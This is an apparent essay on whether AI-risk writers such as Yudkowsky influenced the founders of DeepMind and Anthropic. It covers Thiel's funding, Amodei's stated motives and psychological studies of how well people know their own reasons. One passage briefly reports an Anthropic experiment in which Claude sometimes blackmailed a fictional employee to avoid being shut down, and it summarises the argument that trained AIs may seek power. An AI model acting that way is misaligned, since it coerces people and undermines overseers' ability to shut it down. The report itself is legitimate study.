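Yudkowsky's side of the story is the least documented. Metz and colleagues state that he made the introduction but don't quote him on it, and Hodson's description of the Summit doesn't mention him. By 2010 Yudkowsky believed that nobody should build a powerful AI before working out how to make it safe, so it would be interesting to know why he made the introduction. He may have trusted Legg, who took the danger seriously, or he may have been polite at a party to two speakers at his institute's conference, without meaning to recommend them.

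### Access and money

The founders already meant to build AGI when they arrived in San Francisco with a name, a logo and a research plan, so the Summit did not give them that goal. It gave them a place where an investor was likely to listen to people who wanted to build AGI, when most scientists and investors elsewhere thought the idea hopeless or silly. Legg's standing in Yudkowsky's circle helped them reach Thiel, and that is enough to make Altman's remark about DeepMind's funding true.

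The money mattered a great deal, because with much less of it DeepMind might well have closed before its program learned to play the video game Pong. Hassabis recalled at Stanford that the founders paid themselves no salary and had only a couple of million dollars. They wanted the program to learn the game from nothing but the pixels on the screen. For what felt to him like six months, though he thinks it may have been two, it could not win a point, and he wondered whether they were ten or twenty years too early. Then it scored once, and before long it was winning whole games.

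Thiel's investment also led Hassabis to Musk. In a 2026 podcast interview reproduced in Versolexis' *Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis said they first met at a conference for companies in the Founders Fund portfolio, which included DeepMind and SpaceX. Hassabis asked to see the rocket factory, which led to a lunch there. A good part of the later rivalry between DeepMind and OpenAI therefore goes back to an investment that Yudkowsky's introduction helped bring about.

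It is hard to say whether DeepMind needed that introduction. Hassabis had been trying to reach Thiel for a year, was already on the programme of a conference that Thiel paid for, and had prepared a line about chess that he could use whoever introduced him. He would probably have got his minute with Thiel anyway. The Summit was harder to replace, because few other places brought AGI researchers and rich sympathisers together. Yudkowsky therefore has a stronger claim to credit for co-founding the institute that ran the conference than for making the introduction.

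Thiel's money does not show that he agreed with Yudkowsky either. By 2010 he had been giving to the Institute for more than four years, and both men thought that superintelligence was possible and hugely important. But in 2009 Thiel said he feared it would come too slowly. He could fund both Yudkowsky's research and DeepMind without feeling any conflict, since both were working on AGI when almost nobody else was. He has since turned against Yudkowsky, and in lectures in 2025 he named him and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples of people who want to stop science.

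*The Thinking Game*, a set of notes on a documentary about DeepMind, adds that Thiel wanted the company to move to Silicon Valley and that Hassabis, who took money from Thiel's circle, refused because he disliked a culture where people changed companies every year. In the podcast reproduced by Versolexis, Hassabis also said that London had excellent graduates and less competition for them, and that being away from the Valley's gossip helped people think.

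### Mustafa Suleyman

Suleyman came to DeepMind through Hassabis, whom he had known since they were young. Hodson writes that Hassabis, while still at school, told him the world needed grand simulations to solve its toughest social problems. Suleyman's mother was a nurse in Britain's National Health Service, and he later ran DeepMind's health division, which built a program to warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse.

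Suleyman's connection with the Summit is uncertain. Business Insider reports that Thiel agreed to meet all three founders, but the Substack *Book Review* says that only Hassabis and Legg traveled to America. Metz and colleagues write that all three had a connection to Yudkowsky but do not describe Suleyman's, which may have been only that he was Legg's business partner.

They also quote Suleyman on whether people who fear AI should be building it. "I don't see this as a contradictory position," he told them. He expected huge benefits, and wanted to reduce the harms without halting development. Many people in technology would say the same about cars or medicines. It does not sound much like Yudkowsky, who thinks humanity would not survive a single mistake with superintelligence.

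Suleyman did act on the worry. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders demanded that nobody use their technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. According to Hodson, they had the second condition written into a contract that gave the board control over DeepMind's most important technology. The LessWrong *Book review* describes Suleyman as the most eager of the leaders to press Google for such a board. It also mentions his fear that AI will cause mass unemployment and empty government treasuries. That fear is reasonable, but he did not need Yudkowsky or Bostrom to think of it.

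### One evening, many retellings

The story of the party now appears in so many places that it looks thoroughly confirmed. Much of it probably comes from Hassabis.

Hodson interviewed 25 people for his 2019 article, most of them anonymously. Hassabis declined several interview requests. That September, DeepMind published the chess story on a page for its podcast. The page credits chess with helping Hassabis get start-up funding (DeepMind, 2019). Cade Metz of The New York Times told the founders' story at length in his 2021 book *Genius Makers* (Penguin Random House), and again, with colleagues, in the newspaper in December 2023. Other outlets copied the newspaper version within days.

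| Account | Year | What it adds | Where it seems to come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodson | 2019 | The year spent seeking an invitation; £1.4 million out of £2 million | 25 sources, mostly anonymous |
| DeepMind | 2019 | Chess helped to raise the money | Hassabis |
| Metz's book | 2021 | A full account of the search for money | Metz's interviews |
| Metz and colleagues | 2023 | Hassabis on his preparation; Yudkowsky's introduction | Hassabis for the first; no source named for the second |
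| Business Insider | 2023 | The bishop and the knight | The New York Times |
| Roose's profile of Yudkowsky | 2025 | Nothing about the evening | No source named; Roose also writes for the Times |
| Mallaby's book | 2026 | Legg as the link to Yudkowsky | Interviews, including some with Hassabis |

Business Insider's version adds no evidence, since it credits the Times throughout. Roose may have checked the introduction himself, but he works at the same newspaper as Metz, so readers can't assume the two reported it independently. Mallaby's version is stronger evidence because he did his own interviews. He also gives Legg a part that the Times article leaves out, so somebody evidently told him the story afresh.

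Hodson reported the year of preparation four years before Hassabis confirmed it to the Times, but his report may not be independent evidence. His sources included current and former employees, who could have heard the story from Hassabis. This doesn't make the story false. The talk is on the Summit's record, Thiel's investment is not in dispute, and Hassabis has no obvious reason to invent the party. But the most memorable details, such as the chess remark and the year of preparation, are also the ones that flatter him most.

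Jaan Tallinn, the programmer and donor to Yudkowsky's institute, once corrected a smaller mistake of this kind. Someone had written in an online discussion that "DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel". Tallinn called this "moderately misleading". He said he had not invested in the first round, and that his fund had joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. The writer agreed that the sentence made the two men sound like DeepMind's main backers from the start, and changed it.

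Every word of the original sentence was true, which is why writers can repeat such a claim without checking it. But the claim changes what the funding seems to show. Tallinn gave money to AI safety because he was afraid of superintelligence, and if he had paid for DeepMind's founding, people who shared Yudkowsky's fears would have been owners from the beginning. Tallinn was not in the first round, though. Most of that money came from Thiel and his firm, and Thiel had told the previous year's Summit that he was afraid of waiting too long.

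## What does Dario Amodei say moved him, and whom does he credit?

Tallinn did back another lab from the start, leading the first funding round of Anthropic, which Dario Amodei had founded with his sister Daniela and several colleagues from OpenAI, in 2021. Ten years earlier the two men had been on the same phone call about Yudkowsky's institute. But when Amodei explains what moved him, he talks about Ray Kurzweil, his father's death, the results of his own experiments and a loss of trust in OpenAI. He says he read Yudkowsky early on, but not that it changed his mind.

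### Kurzweil and Bill Joy

In a 2025 Bloomberg Businessweek profile of Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela recalled that he first got interested in AI in college, after reading Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. The book came out in 2005 and he graduated in 2006, so the dates fit.

He has told much the same story himself, without naming the book. In a 2023 conversation before startup founders, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published on its site a16z, he said AI had seemed like science fiction to him as a physics student. Near the end of his degree he looked closely at Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips, and read Kurzweil. He came away feeling that AI "was really going to go somewhere", but he did not know how to work on it.

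Amodei was less enthusiastic about Kurzweil when he spoke to Patel on 8 August 2023, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. He said that by 2005 he had read Kurzweil and "even some of Eliezer's work on the early Internet", and had thought it all looked far away. He may well have believed both that AI would arrive and that it would not arrive soon. Kurzweil had led Legg to do a doctorate in AI, but Amodei did not work in the field until 2014.

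Amodei gives his warmest credit to Bill Joy, in a footnote to *The Adolescence of Technology*, his long January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI. Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" came out in 2000, when Amodei was about seventeen. He writes that he read it then and that it "had a profound impact on me". Joy warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would let a few individuals do the kind of damage that once took a state. Amodei quotes him at length and takes a section title from him, though he thought Joy too pessimistic then and still does.

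Of the people Amodei credits, Joy comes closest to being an AI risk writer, and Joy's alarm began with a conversation with Kurzweil. But the passage Amodei quotes is about people misusing technology, not machines escaping control. In that part of his own essay, Amodei worries most that AI could guide an ordinary malicious person through making a biological weapon.

### His father's illness

On 30 July 2025 the journalist Alex Kantrowitz released an interview with Amodei on his Big Technology podcast. Kantrowitz had heard from people who knew Amodei that his father's illness had affected him deeply, and asked about it. In Singju Post's transcript (2025), Amodei says that his father died in 2006 after a long illness, and that within three or four years the cure rate for the disease rose from 50% to roughly 95%.

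Amodei had just gone to Princeton to become a theoretical physicist. He says his father's death helped persuade him to switch to biology, where he could work on human illness. After some years in the field, he decided that its problems were "beyond human scale" because solving them would take hundreds or thousands of researchers, who struggled to combine what they knew. AI seemed to him the only technology that could overcome that limit.

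Two years earlier, he had given the startup founders a different reason for the same switch. He said he chose neuroscience because it was the closest he could get to studying intelligence. He could have had both reasons, but he emphasised intelligence to people who wanted to hear about AI, and medicine when he was defending himself against the accusation that he wanted to hold AI back.

His career supports the medical motive slightly better. His doctoral research on the retina fits either reason, but he then went to Stanford to study proteins in and around tumours, hoping to detect cancer that had spread, which fits only the medical one. In Kantrowitz's written profile for Big Technology (2025), Jade Wang, who dated Amodei in the early 2010s, also said that his father's death had shaped his path ever since. She knew him before he had an AI company to promote, although she was looking back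 more than ten years later.

Bloomberg Businessweek says Amodei was a teenager when his father died. This must be a mistake if his father died in 2006, because Amodei was born in 1983.

### The curves at Baidu

In November 2014 Amodei joined the American lab of the Chinese company Baidu, under Andrew Ng, whom Altman had cited in his blog post that year. His task was to build the best speech recognition system he could, with plenty of data and computing power. He told Patel that he tried the simplest experiments, adding layers to the network, training it for longer or giving it more data, and that performance kept improving smoothly and predictably. At first he assumed this was true only of speech, but between 2014 and 2017 he saw the same pattern in robotics and in the video game Dota.

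Greg Diamos, who worked with Amodei at Baidu, told Kantrowitz that these results were the most significant discovery he had seen in his life. Amodei also credits Sutskever, whom he thanks most directly for his belief in scaling. They met just before Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, now a rival lab. Sutskever told him, speaking of neural networks, that "the models, they just want to learn", and Amodei says this convinced him that he had found something general.

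In 2017 Amodei wrote a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he described to Patel early in 2026 in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. In it he argued that clever new techniques mattered very little compared with about seven basic things, including the amount of computing power, the amount and variety of data, the length of training, and a training goal that a developer could keep scaling up. Even in 2019 he thought there was only about a 50% chance he was right.

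He showed the memo to only a few people, partly because he had been reading about Leo Szilard, the physicist who saw early how a nuclear chain reaction might work and kept it secret. Yudkowsky has also urged secrecy about dangerous ideas, but Amodei credits Szilard.

When Patel asked why he had drawn such a large conclusion from speech recognition when others had not, Amodei said he didn't know and that it might have been chance. Kurzweil could be part of the answer. He also argued from smooth curves in computing to human-level machines, and someone persuaded by that argument at 22 might have been quicker to trust a smooth curve at 31. Amodei has not made that connection himself.

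Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, told Kantrowitz that Amodei looked at the technology and "assumed it would work", and that anyone who assumes AI will become as smart as a person is bound to worry about safety. On this account, Amodei did not need AI risk writers to make him worry.

Amodei's interest in the danger, however, predates his work with Clark at OpenAI. Both profiles date it to his time at Google, where he went after Baidu. But he was already discussing the Institute's ideas on the phone in 2011, and in 2015, while Amodei was at Baidu, Altman thanked him for reading drafts of "Machine intelligence". Amodei had been talking to people who feared superintelligence for at least three years before he ran the experiments that convinced him it was coming.

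### Why he left OpenAI

Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 and has since become blunter about why. At a Fortune conference in July 2023, transcribed in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he said that he and a group of colleagues believed, more than most people at OpenAI, that models would keep improving with more computing power. They also believed that scaling alone would not give the models good values. He said they trusted one another and wanted to work together.

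In July 2025 Amodei told Kantrowitz that a company's leaders have to be honest people with sincere motives, and that anyone working for a leader who isn't is "just contributing to something bad". He said that his former employers had told a story about doing good, often to recruit people, and that he had come to think it insincere. He did not name Altman. Kantrowitz pointed out that Amodei had been running GPT-3, the model that led to ChatGPT, with about half of OpenAI's computing power. Amodei answered that the person who trains the models does not decide when to release them or how to govern the company.

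The two versions don't conflict, but the second came when Anthropic and OpenAI were fierce competitors and OpenAI's board had already called Altman less than candid. Some people at OpenAI had seen Amodei's concern for safety as a way to take control of the company. Clark remembers spending half his time there trying to convince others of his group's views.

In the same interview, Amodei said OpenAI scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3 to study a technique meant as safety research. He, Paul Christiano and others had invented a way to steer a model by training it on human judgements of its answers, but it did not work on the small models of the time. If he is right, concern about safety helped produce the technology that set off the AI race. Altman said something similar of Yudkowsky in 2023.

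Yudkowsky may have influenced this indirectly, since Christiano had written a paper on mathematical logic with him in 2013. But Amodei also wanted larger models for their own sake. He told the startup founders that GPT-2 looked to him like the beginning of something amazing because there was no limit to how far it could scale. Since he had both motives for building larger models, it is hard to say how much the safety research added.

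### What he says about the pessimists

*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Amodei gets "very angry" when people call him a "doomer". He was answering people who want AI to go faster, and he said that those who call him a doomer have no moral credibility. Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, had accused him of thinking AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie".

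Later in the interview he criticized the actual doomers, saying he had looked at their arguments and they were "a bunch of gobbledygook". He said it made sense to him that AI could endanger humanity as a whole, but not that anyone could logically prove there was no way to make it safe.

Hardly any of the pessimists claim to have a proof that superintelligence can't be made safe. Yudkowsky spent two decades trying to work out how to do it, which suggests he thought it possible. He argues that nobody knows how yet, that today's training methods won't achieve it, and that companies won't wait. Amodei was speaking off the cuff, and he does disagree with Yudkowsky about today's methods, but the position he described is weaker than the one Yudkowsky holds.

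He was more precise in 2023, when he told Patel that two facts were enough to worry him. A powerful enough model that wanted to destroy humanity would be impossible to stop, and developers are bad at controlling the models they have. He saw no need for "convergent instrumental goals or analogies to evolution". The first term comes from Bostrom's circle and refers to aims like survival, which Altman's 2015 post had also called useful to almost any program. The comparison with evolution is a favourite of Yudkowsky's, in which evolution selected humans for having children but they invented contraception. Amodei found the abstract story neither convincing nor absurd. At the Fortune conference a few weeks earlier, he had put the chance of things going wrong at 10% or 20%.

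He also told Patel that AI progress had not matched a diagram that Yudkowsky made and Bostrom adapted for *Superintelligence*. The diagram places the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side on a long scale of intelligence, which implies that an improving AI would pass from one to the other very quickly. Amodei said that models had instead reached human level at different times in different skills, and that the human range had turned out to be wide. He said he would not have expected this ten years earlier, so in about 2013 he apparently expected something closer to the diagram. He doesn't say that he got the idea from Yudkowsky, whom he had read by then, and many people who have never heard of Yudkowsky think of intelligence as a single scale.

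"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Amodei, Christiano and others, cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as an example of the extreme scenarios that dominated public debate. It argues that people could discuss accidents more precisely without such scenarios.

Amodei returned to the pessimists in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). He urged readers to "avoid doomerism", by which he meant treating doom as inevitable and, more generally, thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices had risen to the top, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and calling for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He named none of them, but Yudkowsky fits the description as well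 as anyone. In March 2023 he called in TIME for a worldwide shutdown, enforced by governments with air strikes on data centres if necessary.

Amodei then laid out the pessimists' main argument, which he said was at least twenty years old. In this argument, developers train an AI on a great many tasks, and gaining power helps with nearly all of them. The AI learns that power is generally useful, treats the real world as one more task, and seizes control of it. He called this "a vague conceptual argument" that people had mistaken for proof. He thought its weakest assumption was that an AI single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers had found instead that a model picks up many humanlike characters from the text it learns from, and that later training brings some of them forward.

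Amodei does accept a milder version of the pessimists' argument. He thinks models develop strange behaviour for many reasons, and that some of it will be persistent and some destructive. A model trained on too many stories about machines rebelling might learn to expect machines to rebel. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude sometimes blackmailed a fictional employee who was about to shut it down. Amodei therefore shares the pessimists' conclusion that AI could kill everyone, but not their confidence or their explanation.

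In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz liked much of Amodei's essay but objected to the comparison with religion. Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at MIRI, discussed the essay with the podcaster Liron Shapira. According to Shapira, in *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, one of their complaints was that the talk of inevitable doom was a straw man. The complaint is fair as far as MIRI goes, because MIRI campaigns for a halt and so obviously thinks one could save people. Amodei does think AI development is inevitable. He wrote that stopping it is "fundamentally untenable" because others would build it nearly as fast, a point Vinge had made in 1993 and Altman in 2015.

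### Effective altruists among friends and investors

Anthropic had close early ties to the effective altruism movement. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei were both part of the movement's social circles in 2016, when they shared a house in San Francisco with two other future co-founders. Holden Karnofsky, who edited the record of the 2011 call with Tallinn and went on to run Open Philanthropy, later married Daniela. Sam Bankman-Fried invested a reported $500 million of FTX's money in Anthropic for a stake of about 13.6%, and Kantrowitz writes that several other effective altruists also invested early.

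The founders have since distanced themselves from effective altruism and from Bankman-Fried. Daniela Amodei told Wired in March 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism" and had the impression that it was rather outdated. Dario Amodei told Kantrowitz that he had met Bankman-Fried only four or five times, and had given him non-voting shares because he sounded difficult to deal with. But he also said he had taken the money because Bankman-Fried was excited about AI and interested in making it safe.

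Daniela Amodei's answer was about a label, and she may have disliked it. Her answer would still give readers a poor idea of how many of the people around her belonged to the movement. Dario Amodei's essay suggests that those ties have lasted. He thanked Nick Beckstead and Allan Dafoe, among others, for comments on his drafts, and both had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

### What the missing credit shows

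Anthropic has good reason to play these ties down, because it sells mostly to businesses and wants governments to listen to it about regulation and chip exports. Bankman-Fried went to prison for fraud, and Yudkowsky wants the law to stop companies like Anthropic from building their products. Altman could thank Yudkowsky and look mischievous, but if Amodei did it, he would confirm what his critics already say.

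But his doubts about Yudkowsky's ideas are much older than those reasons. He called the Institute's concepts vague in 2011, when he was a young biophysicist with no company or customers, and made nearly the same complaint in 2026. He can hardly have invented that opinion to please anybody. He also doesn't hide every unfashionable influence, since he told a room of startup founders about Kurzweil, whose predictions many scientists find embarrassing.

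What he did after the 2011 call also suggests that the risk writers deserve little credit for his decision to go into AI. He knew the Institute's case for the overwhelming importance of AI, but he continued in biology for another three years and changed fields after neural networks began to work. If the risk writers had persuaded him, he would probably have moved sooner.

The AI risk writers' influence on the kind of company Amodei founded is harder to judge, because he could have taken up their questions while rejecting their answers. He had been hearing about the danger from Yudkowsky's readers and donors for a decade before Anthropic existed, and some of them helped fund it. Knowing what he told Tallinn and the other early investors in 2021 would help settle this. If he spoke warmly of Yudkowsky or Bostrom to them and stopped when he began raising money from Google and Amazon, he has been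 playing down the writers' influence. If he told the early investors what he now tells interviewers, the writers probably didn't influence him much. His private writing from before 2021 would be better evidence, especially the memos he says he showed to almost no one.

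## Can founders know what influenced them?

Even Amodei's private memos might not show what influenced him, because people can be honest and still be wrong about why they did something. Psychologists on both sides of this debate agree that people know a good deal about what they did, felt and intended, but they have argued for half a century about how well people can tell what caused them to do it. A founder who credits a writer with influencing him is making a claim about causes.

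### Stockings and a swinging cord

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. When asked for a reason, they look for a plausible cause. This feels to them like looking inward, but a stranger could have come up with the same answer.

In one of their studies, they posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair furthest to the right almost four times as often as the pair furthest to the left, yet nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

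Nisbett and Wilson also drew on an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging, and the person typically found the answer within 45 seconds. Slightly less than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. One of the others, a psychology professor, said he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees.

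Maier showed some people a useless hint, a weight twirled on a cord, before showing them the useful one, a cord set moving. All of them said the useless hint had helped and denied that the moving cord had. A founder who read a striking book and also picked up an idea from a colleague is in a similar position. He may sincerely credit the book because it seems more like the kind of thing that changes a life.

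Nisbett ran another experiment with Nancy Bellows to find out where people's explanations come from. Women read a job application from a would-be counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had a superb academic record or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Each reader rated the applicant in four ways and then said how much each detail had swayed her. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed how such details would sway them. In the table, 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

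| Rating of the applicant | Readers' explanations compared with the real effects | Readers' explanations compared with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were right about what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but so were the outsiders, since everybody knows that good grades make someone look clever. On the other three ratings the readers were badly wrong, and their mistakes resembled the outsiders'. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate explanation is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an informed outsider's guess. A founder's claim that a book about superintelligence led him to build AI may well be true, but it fails that test because an informed outsider would have guessed the same.

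They also thought that people expect large effects to have large causes, which is why many find it hard to accept that a man as insignificant as Lee Harvey Oswald changed history. The founder of a company that may transform the world will probably look for a large cause too, and a warning about the fate of humanity seems to fit better than a good salary or a free summer.

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also conceded that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that people may sometimes have been right to think another influence mattered more. Choosing the best stockings also matters little to most people, whereas a founder may spend months deciding whether to start a company.

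### Defending a choice they never made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues used a card trick to make people explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed people the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. Three times in each session, he secretly handed over the other photograph instead.

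People spotted the swap at once in only 46 of 354 cases, or 13%. Including every case that someone later claimed to have noticed raised the figure to no more than 26%. In most of the other cases, people explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some people mentioned features that only the rejected woman had. A few described the woman they had really chosen, praising her smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn, so people sometimes still gave their original reason.

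Johansson told the British Psychological Society's digest that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that people had noticed the swaps but were afraid to say so. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) tried the trick with jam and tea, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps. They missed half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

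A founder is much less likely to be mistaken about which company he started than the participants were about which face they chose, since the faces belonged to strangers, the choices took seconds, and nothing depended on them. But the experiment shows that people can give fluent, detailed reasons for a choice they never made, and feel sure of them. Of the participants who didn't notice that the faces had been swapped, 84% believed they would have noticed such a swap. A founder's confidence about his motives is therefore poor evidence that he is right about them.

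### Memories that follow present opinions

Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman that is closer to a founder's situation, because it concerned an opinion people cared about and an argument that changed it. High school students gave their views on thirty issues, including whether to bus children between schools for racial integration. A week or two later they discussed busing in small groups of like-minded students. Each group also included a student whom the researchers had prepared to argue the other side, and he changed the minds of most of the students who had favoured busing.

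The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions and warned that they would check the answers. Students who had not been in a discussion remembered accurately. The converts recalled that they had always opposed busing, and no student reported that the discussion had changed their mind.

This kind of error would hide an influence rather than invent one. A founder who got his fear of AI from Yudkowsky's essays might honestly believe he had always had it, and credit nobody. The silence of Musk or Hassabis about Yudkowsky is therefore weaker evidence against his influence than it looks.

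In 1989 the psychologist Michael Ross argued that people recall a past attitude by starting from their present one and adjusting it according to their theory of whether such things change. People who assume their opinions are stable therefore remember too little change, while people who believe an experience transformed them remember too much. Ross and Michael Conway had earlier found the second error in students who took a study skills course. The course did not improve their grades, but afterwards they remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time.

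Founders often tell their stories as conversions. A founder who believes a book changed his life may underrate how interested in AI he was before he read it. One who has since quarrelled with the AI risk writers may forget that they once impressed him.

Documents from the time can sometimes rule these errors out. The record of the 2011 phone call confirms Amodei's doubts about Yudkowsky, and Yudkowsky's 1998 message confirms much of what he later recalled about his reasoning when he was young.

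### The case for trusting self-reports

Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can report their own thinking reliably if researchers ask them properly. In their model, whatever a person attends to passes through short-term memory, and he can report it while it is there or shortly afterwards. He can only guess at anything he never attended to. In one set of card-sorting experiments they cite, people said which rule they were following before placing each card, and the placement contradicted the stated rule in 11 of 34,408 trials.

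Ericsson and Simon argued that many of Nisbett and Wilson's questions could not be answered from memory. Researchers asked people why they had taken more electric shock than average, for example, but nobody can remember a comparison with strangers in another group. Ericsson and Simon also pointed out that in Maier's experiment, everyone who described reaching the solution in several steps mentioned the hint, while those who left it out remembered the answer arriving all at once.

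They quoted an earlier psychologist, Karl Duncker, who thought an account of one's thinking was "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". Such an account may leave out a great deal.

Their defence hardly applies to founders, however. Ericsson and Simon trusted people who describe particular thoughts soon after having them, and they expected less reliable answers when the questioner asks for motives, wants a general summary or waits too long. A podcast host who asks a founder what got him into AI twenty years ago is asking for a motive and a general summary, long after the event.

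Other critics attacked the experiments. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) objected that Nisbett and Wilson had used unsuitable statistical tests and had stated their claim in a way that no evidence could refute. Smith and Miller also reanalysed the job-applicant experiment and found clear signs that the readers had some access to their own reasoning. They thought researchers should ask when people have such access, not whether they have it. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called the original review selective and argued that participants may have picked up cues about what the experimenters expected.

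*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical critique, argues that psychologists have drawn the wrong lesson from the stockings experiment. Introspection is supposed to reveal the process of deciding, and the position of the stockings was a cause of the decision rather than part of that process. A shopper could know that she had compared the weave of two pairs without knowing that the layout of the table had influenced the comparison. This is a good defence of introspection, but it doesn't make founders' statements of credit more reliable, because "Yudkowsky was critical" is a claim about a cause, much like a claim that the layout of the table affected a shopper's choice.

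The best recent evidence for self-knowledge comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, which differed in nine features, such as size or quality of plot. Participants then said how much each feature had mattered to them, and the researchers worked out from the choices how much weight each person had given it. The average correlation between the reported weights and those worked out from the choices was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 for films. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices, and could earn money for a correct answer, judged the weights less accurately than the participant did. So these participants passed the test that Nisbett and Wilson had set.

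The participants had a much easier task than a founder does, though. They had just made the same sort of choice a hundred times, and the researchers gave them a list of everything that could have mattered. A founder usually decides to start an AI lab only once, and has to draw up the list himself.

Careful questioning can also help. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the card trick with thirty students. After one of the three swaps, an interviewer helped the student relive the choice before turning the photograph over. He asked the student to hear the question again and see the two pictures, then went through the decision moment by moment. He asked how each thing had happened but never why, because "why" invites theories. The students detected the swap in 80% of these cases, compared with 33% without the interview.

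The interviewer knew which photographs he had swapped, so he could have hinted at the swaps, although the researchers checked the transcripts for prompting. Students who recognised the wrong face also showed only that they remembered what they had chosen, which is easier than knowing why they chose it. Still, a journalist could use the same method with a founder, asking where he was when he read the book, who had recommended it and what he did the following week.

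### How founders learn to tell the story

Unlike the participants in these experiments, founders have a reason to rehearse their answers. Michael Lounsbury and Mary Ann Glynn argued in 2001 that storytelling is part of how entrepreneurs raise money. A new company has no record for investors to judge, so the founder tells a story that makes an unfamiliar business seem understandable and legitimate. Mentioning a connection with somebody the audience already respects is an easy way to do that.

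In 2005, Pino Audia and Christopher Rider argued that the most popular founding story in American business, in which a couple of young men invent something in a garage, leaves out the most important part. Founders typically get their knowledge, contacts and confidence from working in existing organisations. David Packard had worked at General Electric before he and William Hewlett rented their garage, and Steve Wozniak was a Hewlett-Packard engineer when he designed the first Apple computer. The garage stayed in the story and the employers dropped out because the garage is more vivid. For the same reason, the founder of an AI lab may remember the influence of a book by a famous futurist more readily than that of a supervisor or a run of experiments.

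Some founding stories are false. For years reporters repeated that Pierre Omidyar had created eBay so that his fiancée could trade Pez dispensers. Adam Cohen revealed in his 2002 history of the company that a publicist had invented this because Omidyar's real interest, building a perfect market, bored journalists.

None of the AI founders' accounts looks invented in that way, but they can vary with the audience, as Amodei's reasons for moving into biology did. A speaker will repeat a version that audiences like, and after enough retellings he may remember that version better than the events.

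### Events and causes

Reports of events deserve more trust than reports of causes. "I read this book" and "she introduced us" describe things the speaker could observe, and an email, a conference programme or a witness may confirm them. People do get events wrong, and Musk and the journalists disagree about the year of his quarrel with Page, but a guest list could in principle help settle the date. There is no comparable record of whether a book caused someone to start a company.

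Founders' reports of what they thought or felt at a given moment fall somewhere in between. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know their own emotions and plans better than any observer does. Musk's 2016 email about the stress DeepMind was causing him described his state of mind at the time, and there is little reason to doubt it. He would be less reliable if he tried to say which conversation or book had led him to feel that way.

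A founder's early accounts are better evidence than later ones. Nisbett and Wilson expected people's explanations to become more stereotyped over time, as they forget the real influences and fill the gaps with likely ones. A founder has also had less practice telling the story early on. Unprompted remarks are better evidence than answers to questions, since an interviewer who asks about Bostrom has already suggested him as an influence.

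Detail in an account is useful evidence if it concerns events. Ericsson and Simon noted that anybody can claim to have solved a problem in stages, but it is hard to describe the particular stages correctly without remembering them. Yudkowsky's 1998 message about Vinge, which gives a page number, is a good example of this kind of detail. Detailed reasons are much weaker evidence, because the people in the card trick gave them just as readily for choosing faces they had turned down.

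Legg recalls reading Kurzweil while working as a software engineer, and his memory of that event is very probably accurate. His belief that the book shaped his views is a claim about cause, which he made more than twenty years later. Altman was also making a late claim about cause when he said Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision to start openai", and he gave no date, conversation or essay that anyone could check.

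## How much does a statement of credit prove?

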